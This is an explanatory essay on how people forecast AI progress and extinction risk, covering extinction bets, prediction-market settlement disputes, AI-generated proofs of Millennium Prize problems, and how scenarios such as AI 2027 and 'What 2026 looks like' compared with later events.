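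### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on extinction if the one who expects survival pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI fanciful, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date (Caplan 2017).

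Suppose Yudkowsky discounts future money at a real interest rate r (the rate after inflation) and must wait T years to repay. He breaks even if his probability of doom is

q = 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ/2.

With r at 2 percent and T at 13, that is 35 percent, but Yudkowsky's acceptance may not mean that he thought doom at least that likely. The bet was also a loan, and doubling the money in 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of 5.5 percent a year. If he could have borrowed from a bank for less, the bank loan would have been better whatever he believed, because he wouldn't have had to repay the bank after the end of the world either. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and Caplan himself called it primarily a bet on interest rates.

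Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, and Caplan had a perfect betting record, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

A shorter bet is better evidence of belief. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to a second pessimist, who will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. With less than four years to go, this is like borrowing at about 19 percent a year or more, which few people with good credit would do without another reason. At the same 2 percent discount rate, the bet breaks even if the probability of the world ending is about 46 percent.

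The stakes can also be larger, as in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn expects AGI within five years and gives it roughly a 90 percent chance of causing doom, while his opponent puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Many other terms would have suited them both, so the terms they chose don't show precisely what either believes. The lender also has to trust the borrower for years, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment. That makes it hard for an exchange to turn these private loans into a market with a public price.

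Bettors who trust each other can also settle a bet with vague terms, whereas strangers on an exchange need written rules. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if AI transforms the economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if, for example, world output reaches at least four times a stated baseline. Caplan judges whether it plausibly has, even though he would have to pay.

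### Three meanings of AGI

The main AGI questions on Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket have very different rules.

| Question | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test (judges can't tell it from a person in conversation), does well on a reasoning test and on school-leaving mathematics, and masters the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with little practice |
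| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, and scores highly on a wide range of exams and on programming problems |
| Kalshi and Polymarket, OpenAI contracts | OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has achieved AGI |

An AI that could do nearly all office work but couldn't control a robot might satisfy the first question but would fail the second. The third would depend on OpenAI, which could announce AGI early to impress investors or avoid the term on its lawyers' advice. Even the detailed tests can become outdated. The "weakly general" question defines its Turing test by reference to the Loebner Prize contest, which has since ended.

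Throughout 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI several years later than weakly general AI. Both forecasts have moved in the same direction, though. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on such thresholds have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even where the rules require robotics. The direction may therefore be more informative than any one date, and averaging the three questions gives a number that doesn't describe any event.

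### How Polymarket settles an argument

On Polymarket, someone proposes a result and puts up a bond. The result stands unless someone challenges it by matching the bond within the challenge period, as CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* explains. After two challenges, the question goes to a vote of people who hold the token of UMA, a separate cryptocurrency project, and those with more tokens get more votes. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority and penalises those who don't. This gives voters a reason to predict how others will vote, which is usually but not always the same as finding the right answer.

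One such vote decided a $237 million market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit by the end of June 2025. He usually wore military clothing, but at a NATO summit that month he appeared in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Many news outlets called this a suit, but others disagreed, and DL News quotes the view that it was not a suit "per definition". The token holders voted "No".

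A dispute in June 2026 is more relevant to AI planners. Traders had bet more than $120 million on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran, and on 15 June the two countries reached a memorandum of understanding, which critics called an interim measure. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), 99 percent of the voting power backed "Yes" two days later. Voters who expect one side to win have a reason to join it, so that margin doesn't show that the wording was clear.

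A Wall Street Journal investigation cited by The Defiant (2026) found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. The newspaper linked at least 60 percent of active voters to live Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money at stake. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in roughly the first five months of 2026. That is about 1 percent of the markets added in that period, assuming the site added them at the same rate as it has since 2024, but the share is probably much higher among vaguely worded questions.

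A contract on an AI treaty could easily be hard to settle cleanly. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a binding treaty and a 10 percent chance of a vague joint declaration instead, which the voters who settle the contract would accept as a treaty half the time. A contract that pays $1 should then cost 15 cents, and a planner who reads that price as the chance of a binding treaty will estimate 15 percent instead of 10.

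### The prize contracts and the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it as solved. People who had bet that AI would solve one of these problems might have expected to be paid.

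Four open contracts covered something like this event. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* reproduces the rules of Kalshi's contract. Two more are Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*. The fourth is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

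| Contract | Earlier probability | Main requirement | Does the September proof qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 38% before 2030 (June 2026) | Clay announces a prize for a positive proof, not a disproof | Not yet, and perhaps never |
| Manifold, before 2030 | 31% (July 2025) | Peer review or Clay's acceptance, with no mathematical insights from people | Not before peer review, and then arguably |
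| Metaculus | 26.5% before 2030 (June 2026) | An independent AI, with a proof or disproof in a peer-reviewed journal | Not before publication, and then arguably |
| Manifold, before 2032 | – | An AI-driven solution, without Clay's recognition | Probably |

Kalshi's ban on disproofs is a poor fit for the Navier–Stokes problem, because Clay's official version lists four statements and proving any of them solves it. Statements A and B are that the flow always stays smooth, and C and D are that it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the result as establishing C and D, and calls such a result a disproof. A holder of "Yes" could reply that a proof of C is a positive proof of a statement Clay wrote. OpenAI also doesn't intend to claim the prize.

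The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before a prize is awarded. A prize before 2028 would therefore need a solution published by the end of 2025, and mathematicians had accepted none by then. Yet in June 2026 Kalshi's contract for that deadline still stood at 13 percent, probably because traders had not read the prize rules. Unless Clay waived the two-year wait, anyone who bought "No" at 87 cents would earn about 15 percent in 18 months.

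The requirement that AI work alone is harder to apply. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to gather the best insights from each group of AI agents and pass them to other groups. The insights came from the agents, so people arguably added no mathematics, but people did choose which problem deserved more effort. Manifold's 2030 contract also limits human help with training to "publicly available" data. OpenAI thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from two mathematicians working on related problems helped improve its models.

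The ban on disproofs doesn't apply to the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof raises other difficulties. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude, so it may not count as an AI's independent work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of computer-checkable code instead of a conventional paper. The code passed independent checks, but the Clay Institute also requires mathematicians to understand the proof, according to *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

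Polymarket's contract might have paid sooner. Under its terms, which Struct reproduces, a prize "or otherwise" a solved problem would count, though Clay's announcements were the main source for settling the bet. The contract expired at the end of 2025. With rules like these, a low price may mean that traders doubt AI's ability, or only that they expect journals and committees to be slow.

### Betting on something nearer

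The simplest substitute for an unpayable contract is a contract on a near-term event that bears on the same question. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or that take over more than half of AI research. Contracts on such events can pay out within a few years, while the traders are still alive.

The market then supplies only part of the calculation. The forecaster in the earlier example puts extinction at 30 percent if a warning event happens and 5 percent if it doesn't, and no market tests either estimate. If the market gives the event a 20 percent chance, her overall estimate of extinction risk is 10 percent. If the market price doubles to 40 percent, her estimate rises to 15 percent.

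People can also disagree about what a proxy event shows after it has happened. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the hypothesis was the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Someone who thinks skill at checkable problems won't carry over to gaining power could accept the proof and barely change her estimate of extinction risk. For the proxy to settle anything between the two sides, they would need to write down their conditional probabilities beforehand.

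### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards people for predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will estimate. If each group expects the other to research the question carefully, it has a reason to do the same. In the researchers' tests on questions with known answers, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. They also used it to estimate the effects of pandemic policies, where nobody could observe what would have happened without them.

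The evidence from answerable questions may not apply to extinction. Forecasters of elections or prices have learned from past mistakes, so a good group's median is probably close to the truth, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. If a forecaster believes the risk is 20 percent but expects the other group to choose 3 percent, she scores best by answering 3 percent. The method therefore measures what informed people expect one another to believe, and it can hide the opinion of someone who knows more.

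Self-resolving markets apply a similar idea to trading. In a 2023 design by Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen, people report probabilities one after another, and the market may end at random after any report. Most people earn money according to how far they moved the probability towards the final report, which replaces the missing outcome. The last few receive a fixed fee.

With Hanson's scoring rule and b set at $100, a trader who raises the probability from 10 to 20 percent gains about $4.40 if the final report is 20 percent and loses about $3.70 if it is 10 percent. She would expect the same gain or loss in an ordinary market if the true probability were 20 or 10 percent, respectively. She doesn't know when the market will end, so she can't wait until the last moment to push the probability, as she might in the Manifold market whose creator plans to consult its prices.

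Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs and interpret evidence in compatible ways, but people who disagree about AI extinction mostly don't. There may also be other equilibria. For example, if all traders expect the others to repeat 5 percent, each does best by repeating it too.

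### Reading interest rates

Caplan's point that an extinction bet is mainly a bet on interest rates also works in reverse. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real interest rates. If AI will soon make people much richer, they have less reason to save now, and if it will kill them, they have none. In both cases they would save less and borrow more. A standard simplified formula is

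r = ρ + θg + h,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1, growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, r is 3 percent. Certain growth of 30 percent a year would raise it to 31.

Real rates in the United States were then roughly 1.5 percent, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. They also found that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates, which supports the link in the formula. The argument has an advantage over Manifold's doom markets because enormous sums depend on bond prices, and a pessimist can benefit before the predicted catastrophe by borrowing and spending. Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be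 borrowing heavily for that purpose.

Borrowing is a poor bet for someone with a moderate fear, though, because she will probably have to repay. Lenders also limit what she can borrow, so her opinion barely affects the rate. A professional investor who bets that rates will rise profits only if other investors change their minds in time. And workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, not less. Rates also respond to government debt, central banks and the cost of building data centres, so a rise wouldn't prove that investors expected transformative AI.

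Small probabilities barely change interest rates, which is the more serious limit for scenario weights. A 5 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.5 percent a year, so it adds only half a percentage point to r. An equal chance of explosive growth adds at most the same amount, because at the extreme it makes a saved dollar worthless in that future, as extinction does. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors aren't nearly sure transformative AI is coming soon, but a planner can't use them to tell a 5 percent scenario from a 1 percent one.

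## How published AI scenarios compared with events

Because a detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, graders count how many of its claims were right, or measure how fast events are moving compared with the story, rather than judge whether all of it came true. For a set of scenarios, they can also check whether any resembles what happened.

### Three ways to grade a scenario

A grader who counts claims splits a scenario into statements and marks each one right, partly right or wrong. The result depends on which statements the grader picks. "The hype is building" and "the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ calculations" would each count once, though the second is much harder to get right. Related claims also tend to be right or wrong together, and the count leaves out important events that the scenario never mentioned.

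The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* mainly by its pace of progress. For each numerical claim, the group compares how long a change took in the story with how long it really took. In the story, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, just under three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at about 44 percent of the story's speed. Averaging many such figures gives an overall pace, and dividing the time left until the story's later events by that pace gives a new forecast.

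If a set of scenarios has probabilities attached, a grader can score it by the probability given to the scenario that happened. With five scenarios, a planner who gave that scenario 40 percent scores twice as high as one who gave each scenario 20 percent. But an overconfident planner who happened to give it 90 percent would score higher still, so a single set is weak evidence of a planner's skill.

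### "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, though he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. Collier (2026) reviewed the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table gives the main claims.

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
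|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | 2022 | Right |
| The largest models earn back their training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right: training cost over $100 million, and OpenAI's yearly revenue passed $2 billion |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | 2024 | Close: xAI used about 3 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2 |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but two years early |
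| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| Models write notes to themselves and run for longer before answering | 2024–2025 | Right: developers now call this chain-of-thought |
| AI systems become agents by training on games such as *Diplomacy* | 2025 | Half right: agents arrived, but developers trained them on maths, coding and web research |
| AI propaganda spreads through politics | 2024–2026 | Much less than he feared |
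| The internet splits into rival ideological territories | 2026 | Wrong |
| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Right |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 claims for 2022 to 2024 and marks 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share marked fully right fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 50 percent for 2023 and 44 percent for 2024. Kokotajlo wrote each year of the scenario assuming the earlier years had gone as he described, so some decline was likely.

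The evaluator spent about an hour marking the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after consulting Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Still, the main correct predictions are easy to confirm, and few people were making them in 2021.

It is harder to say how much of this was skill. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and people discuss his story today partly because it did well. In 2021 he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story that they had written that year and that had done better. The challenge is fair, but the proper test would compare his story with all the others written at the time, including the forgotten ones.

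### *AI 2027* at 65 percent speed

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, though results varied widely between measures. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

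The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Across all 15, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. The group thought weighting all 15 equally gave computing power too much influence, so it averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent.

That choice moves the forecast start of the takeoff by almost a year. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84 percent it would begin in about May 2027, and at 58 percent in about April 2028. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

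A pace below 100 percent doesn't mean the authors' forecast was wrong. *AI 2027* now carries a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed. On that reading, the authors thought there was about an 80 percent chance that events would move more slowly than the story.

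Some of the individual figures are also hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a "time horizon", the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 80 percent success, the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the 2025 model by Kokotajlo's group, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The group also estimated how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, and put progress at 17 percent of the story's pace, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Kokotajlo says the rate of improvement since then has been close to what he expected.

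In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. However, it dropped some predictions that the earlier grading had included, namely the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Some of the increase could therefore come from the change in the list rather than from faster progress.

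The scenario's clearest political miss was having the Chinese government merge the country's AI efforts and concentrate its computing power by mid-2026. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The scenario did better on the technical gap, putting Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. Its authors later estimated about four months.

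### How independent graders marked it

A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has tracked 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. About a year after publication, the totals were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 percent. The share rises to 61 percent without the nine untestable predictions, and to 87 percent without the "emerging" ones as well. All three percentages are correct, but quoting only one can make the story look either mediocre or very accurate.

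Judging whether an event matches the scenario also takes some interpretation. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares a passage in which the leading AI company sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety with a dispute in February 2026. The US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge later blocked the order. In both cases, concern about safety is treated as disloyalty, but the scenario involves individual employees, while the real dispute involved a whole company. A strict grader would probably call this a miss, while a generous one would probably call it a hit that came more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

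The story matches events more closely on hacking. In it, an AI becomes a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, and attributed this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

FutureSearch isn't entirely independent, since its forecasters contributed to the timeline forecast published with *AI 2027*. But they were the most cautious contributors and had not expected superhuman coders until 2032. FutureSearch moved that date to 2031 after the comparison.

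The authors have even more freedom. They choose the measures, the method of averaging and which of two conflicting paths counts as their prediction. They show little sign of having used this freedom to make the scenario look more accurate. They published a spreadsheet of the results, preferred the lower of their two averages, and counted the 17 percent against themselves. But readers have to take their choices on trust, and would have less need to if the authors had fixed the list of claims, the tests and the averaging rule in April 2025 and let someone else score the results.

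### The authors' own dates

The authors' forecasts moved away from 2027 and then back toward it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The table shows how their median dates for an "automated coder" changed after that. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

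| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | about mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. The model Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The August dates aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, because by then the authors explicitly assumed that nobody would slow AI development.

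Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years in seven months, for an event he expected within four years. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a planner who used his median in January to weight a set of scenarios would have needed very different weights by August to match his forecast.

In November the authors revised their forecast again. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main results in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Since October 2025, the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called that guess very uncertain.

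Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They attributed 0.8 of the extra speed of 0.9 to AI, which gives roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The AI-driven speed-up was therefore five months ahead of the scenario. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

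Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. Either the model was too confident or METR's figure is too high. METR said a figure as low as 1.3 wouldn't surprise it, and the same arithmetic would then give a speed-up of only 1.24.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic had METR remove some of the evidence from the public report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had first endorsed METR's findings but later doubted the conclusions others drew from them. He thinks extra computing power for experiments probably caused much of the speed-up. He also argues that evidence about automating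 AI research can't show whether an automated researcher would soon lead to superintelligence, the step many sceptics dispute.

### Naam's objection

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time-horizon forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the time horizon in the original *AI 2027* was 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. An extrapolation of METR's results to September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

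The forecast in *AI 2027* and the internal figures are not directly comparable. The forecast concerned tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have results that a computer can usually check. The internal figures come from everyday research work, where instructions are vague and some requests may be impossible. If 15 percent of the requests were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. An employee who knows a project also finishes faster than an outsider, so the same task may count as shorter inside a company than on a benchmark. Neither internal figure comes from Anthropic, whose speed-up persuaded the authors to change their dates.

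Naam's evidence on growth is better. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the story or METR's trend implied, and comparing a company with itself removes many of those differences. But four months is a short period, and if staff give harder work to better models, the measured horizon could stay flat while the models improve.

By the authors' own grading, progress on the benchmark was 0.66 to 1.04 times the pace they forecast, so the 111-fold gap doesn't mean their forecast was wrong by a factor of 111. Naam's figures are a stronger objection to the next part of the scenario, in which AI systems take over real research. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness, because it also comes from tests that mostly have clear goals and checkable answers.

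### "Situational Awareness"

"Situational Awareness", an essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". A scorecard from mid-2026 divides the essay into eight predictions. Three were on track: models that outperform college graduates at knowledge work, progress in computing power and algorithms, and enormous investment. AGI by 2027 and a formal US government AI project by 2027 or 2028 were still open, and it was too early to judge two others.

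The scorecard marks one prediction wrong: that open models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. The mark depends on how one reads the essay, because the very best models did remain proprietary. The scorecard uses the broader reading because the essay's case for treating AI models as state secrets relied on it.

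Revenue isn't among the eight. Aschenbrenner had sketched an annual revenue rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. The count is too small to support much of a conclusion, since including revenue would change it from three right and one wrong to three right and two wrong.

### Whole sets

The Centre for Future Generations scenarios start in mid-2025, so their first 18 months can be compared with events. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026 and investment dries up. However, METR found that progress had accelerated, and investment has exceeded even Aschenbrenner's projections. In "Big AI", Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, which now looks unlikely.

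"Diplomacy" matches events more closely on technology. In the scenario, companies use AI to speed up their own research and quietly hold back their most advanced systems. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, although it did so publicly. But in the scenario, an alarming safety test in 2026 also leads to international coordination and a pause in development, whereas Lifland and colleagues were still calling for a pause in November 2026.

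The centre's scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research drives rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control it. Late 2026 fits the combination of rapid progress and several competitors, but this is only a small success because any outcome would fit one of the four combinations. A scenario set is useful if one of its storylines prepares people for something specific. So far, the closest storyline has been right about AI systems but wrong about how governments would act.

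The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in 2023, ranging from "AI Disappoints" to "Unpredictable Advanced AI". It is too early to judge them, although METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated already makes "AI Disappoints" look doubtful. The four futures that Kilian and colleagues published in 2022 are even harder to judge, because in the mildest, advanced AI arrives more than forty years later.

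No set of AI scenarios appears to have been published with probabilities and scored afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided against it, and the ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected weren't probabilities. Prediction markets do give probabilities for Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, but the earliest deadline is 2050. The track record so far is therefore limited to individual scenarios, and there is no direct evidence that anyone can assign accurate probabilities to a whole set.

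### Technology and politics

Nardo argues that AI forecasters have been much better at predicting technology than politics, economics or culture. Most of the successes she lists for "What 2026 looks like" are technical, such as chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, while most of the failures are social, including its predictions about propaganda, a divided internet and political bubbles. *AI 2027* was wrong about the centralisation of China's laboratories, and "Diplomacy" has followed the same pattern.

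A plausible reason for the difference is that computing power and benchmark scores have followed fairly steady trends for years, which forecasters can extrapolate, while political trends reverse more easily. In 2021 Kokotajlo saw technology companies using moderation to influence public debate, and expected them to do it more effectively with AI until conservatives built their own internet. He now thinks companies largely stopped because the practice became unpopular, and some of them went on to support Donald Trump.

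Some of Kokotajlo's predictions don't fit this pattern. He foresaw the political fight over chip exports but was wrong about two technical matters, chip factories and training agents on games. He also isn't sure how wrong he was about propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

The Hamburg consultant found the opposite pattern in *AI 2027*, with predictions about safety, security and governance coming true earlier than those about capabilities. Much of that disagreement probably comes from differences in how predictions were categorized. The main example of an early "security" prediction was an AI that finds software flaws, which Nardo could reasonably count as a technical success.

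The political claims may also have been harder to get right. An internet run by a Christian coalition, with its own email and payment systems, is a far more specific prediction than "AI assistants will become useful". Nobody has yet run a fair test, which would compare technical and political claims of equal difficulty from many authors. Nardo's pattern rests largely on two stories by the same author, so it is a reasonable working assumption but not an established result.

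These scenarios have been wrong most often about political events, which matters because the authors' latest dates leave politics out. Suppose a planner accepts a 60 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and sees a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. Her overall probability should then be 0.60 × 0.75, or 45 percent. Benchmarks and company data can help her check the 60 percent, but the 25 percent depends on a political forecast.

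## How panels, crowds, markets and AI forecasters did on AI progress

Planners usually take their probabilities from larger groups than the few people who write the scenarios. Several such groups have forecast AI progress since 2022. On the questions that have resolved, most groups underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, but they overestimated some of AI's effects on society and underestimated others.

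### The 2022 tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on particular risks, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities for four AI results, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

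| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four AI questions, even though the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

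The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so scepticism about new technology doesn't fully explain why they underestimated AI progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

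Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

The researchers had also hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A planner therefore can't use these results to choose between an expert's high estimate of extinction risk and a superforecaster's low one.

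### Scoring one miss

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 percent scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6 percent scored 0.835. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007 respectively.

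The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first part, which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The second part is smallest when q equals p. Suppose the right probability for the olympiad result was 20 percent. A forecast of 2.3 percent would then have an expected score only 0.03 worse than a forecast of 20 percent, so it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

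The Brier score is also a poor test of very small probabilities, which planners often need. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 percent scores 0.980, and one who gave it 0.01 percent scores 0.9998. The scores are nearly equal, but a scenario weight calculated from the second forecast would be a hundred times smaller. A good average Brier score therefore doesn't show that a forecaster's small probabilities are even roughly right.

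### 421 forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and X, and respondents were unusually bullish about AI progress. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

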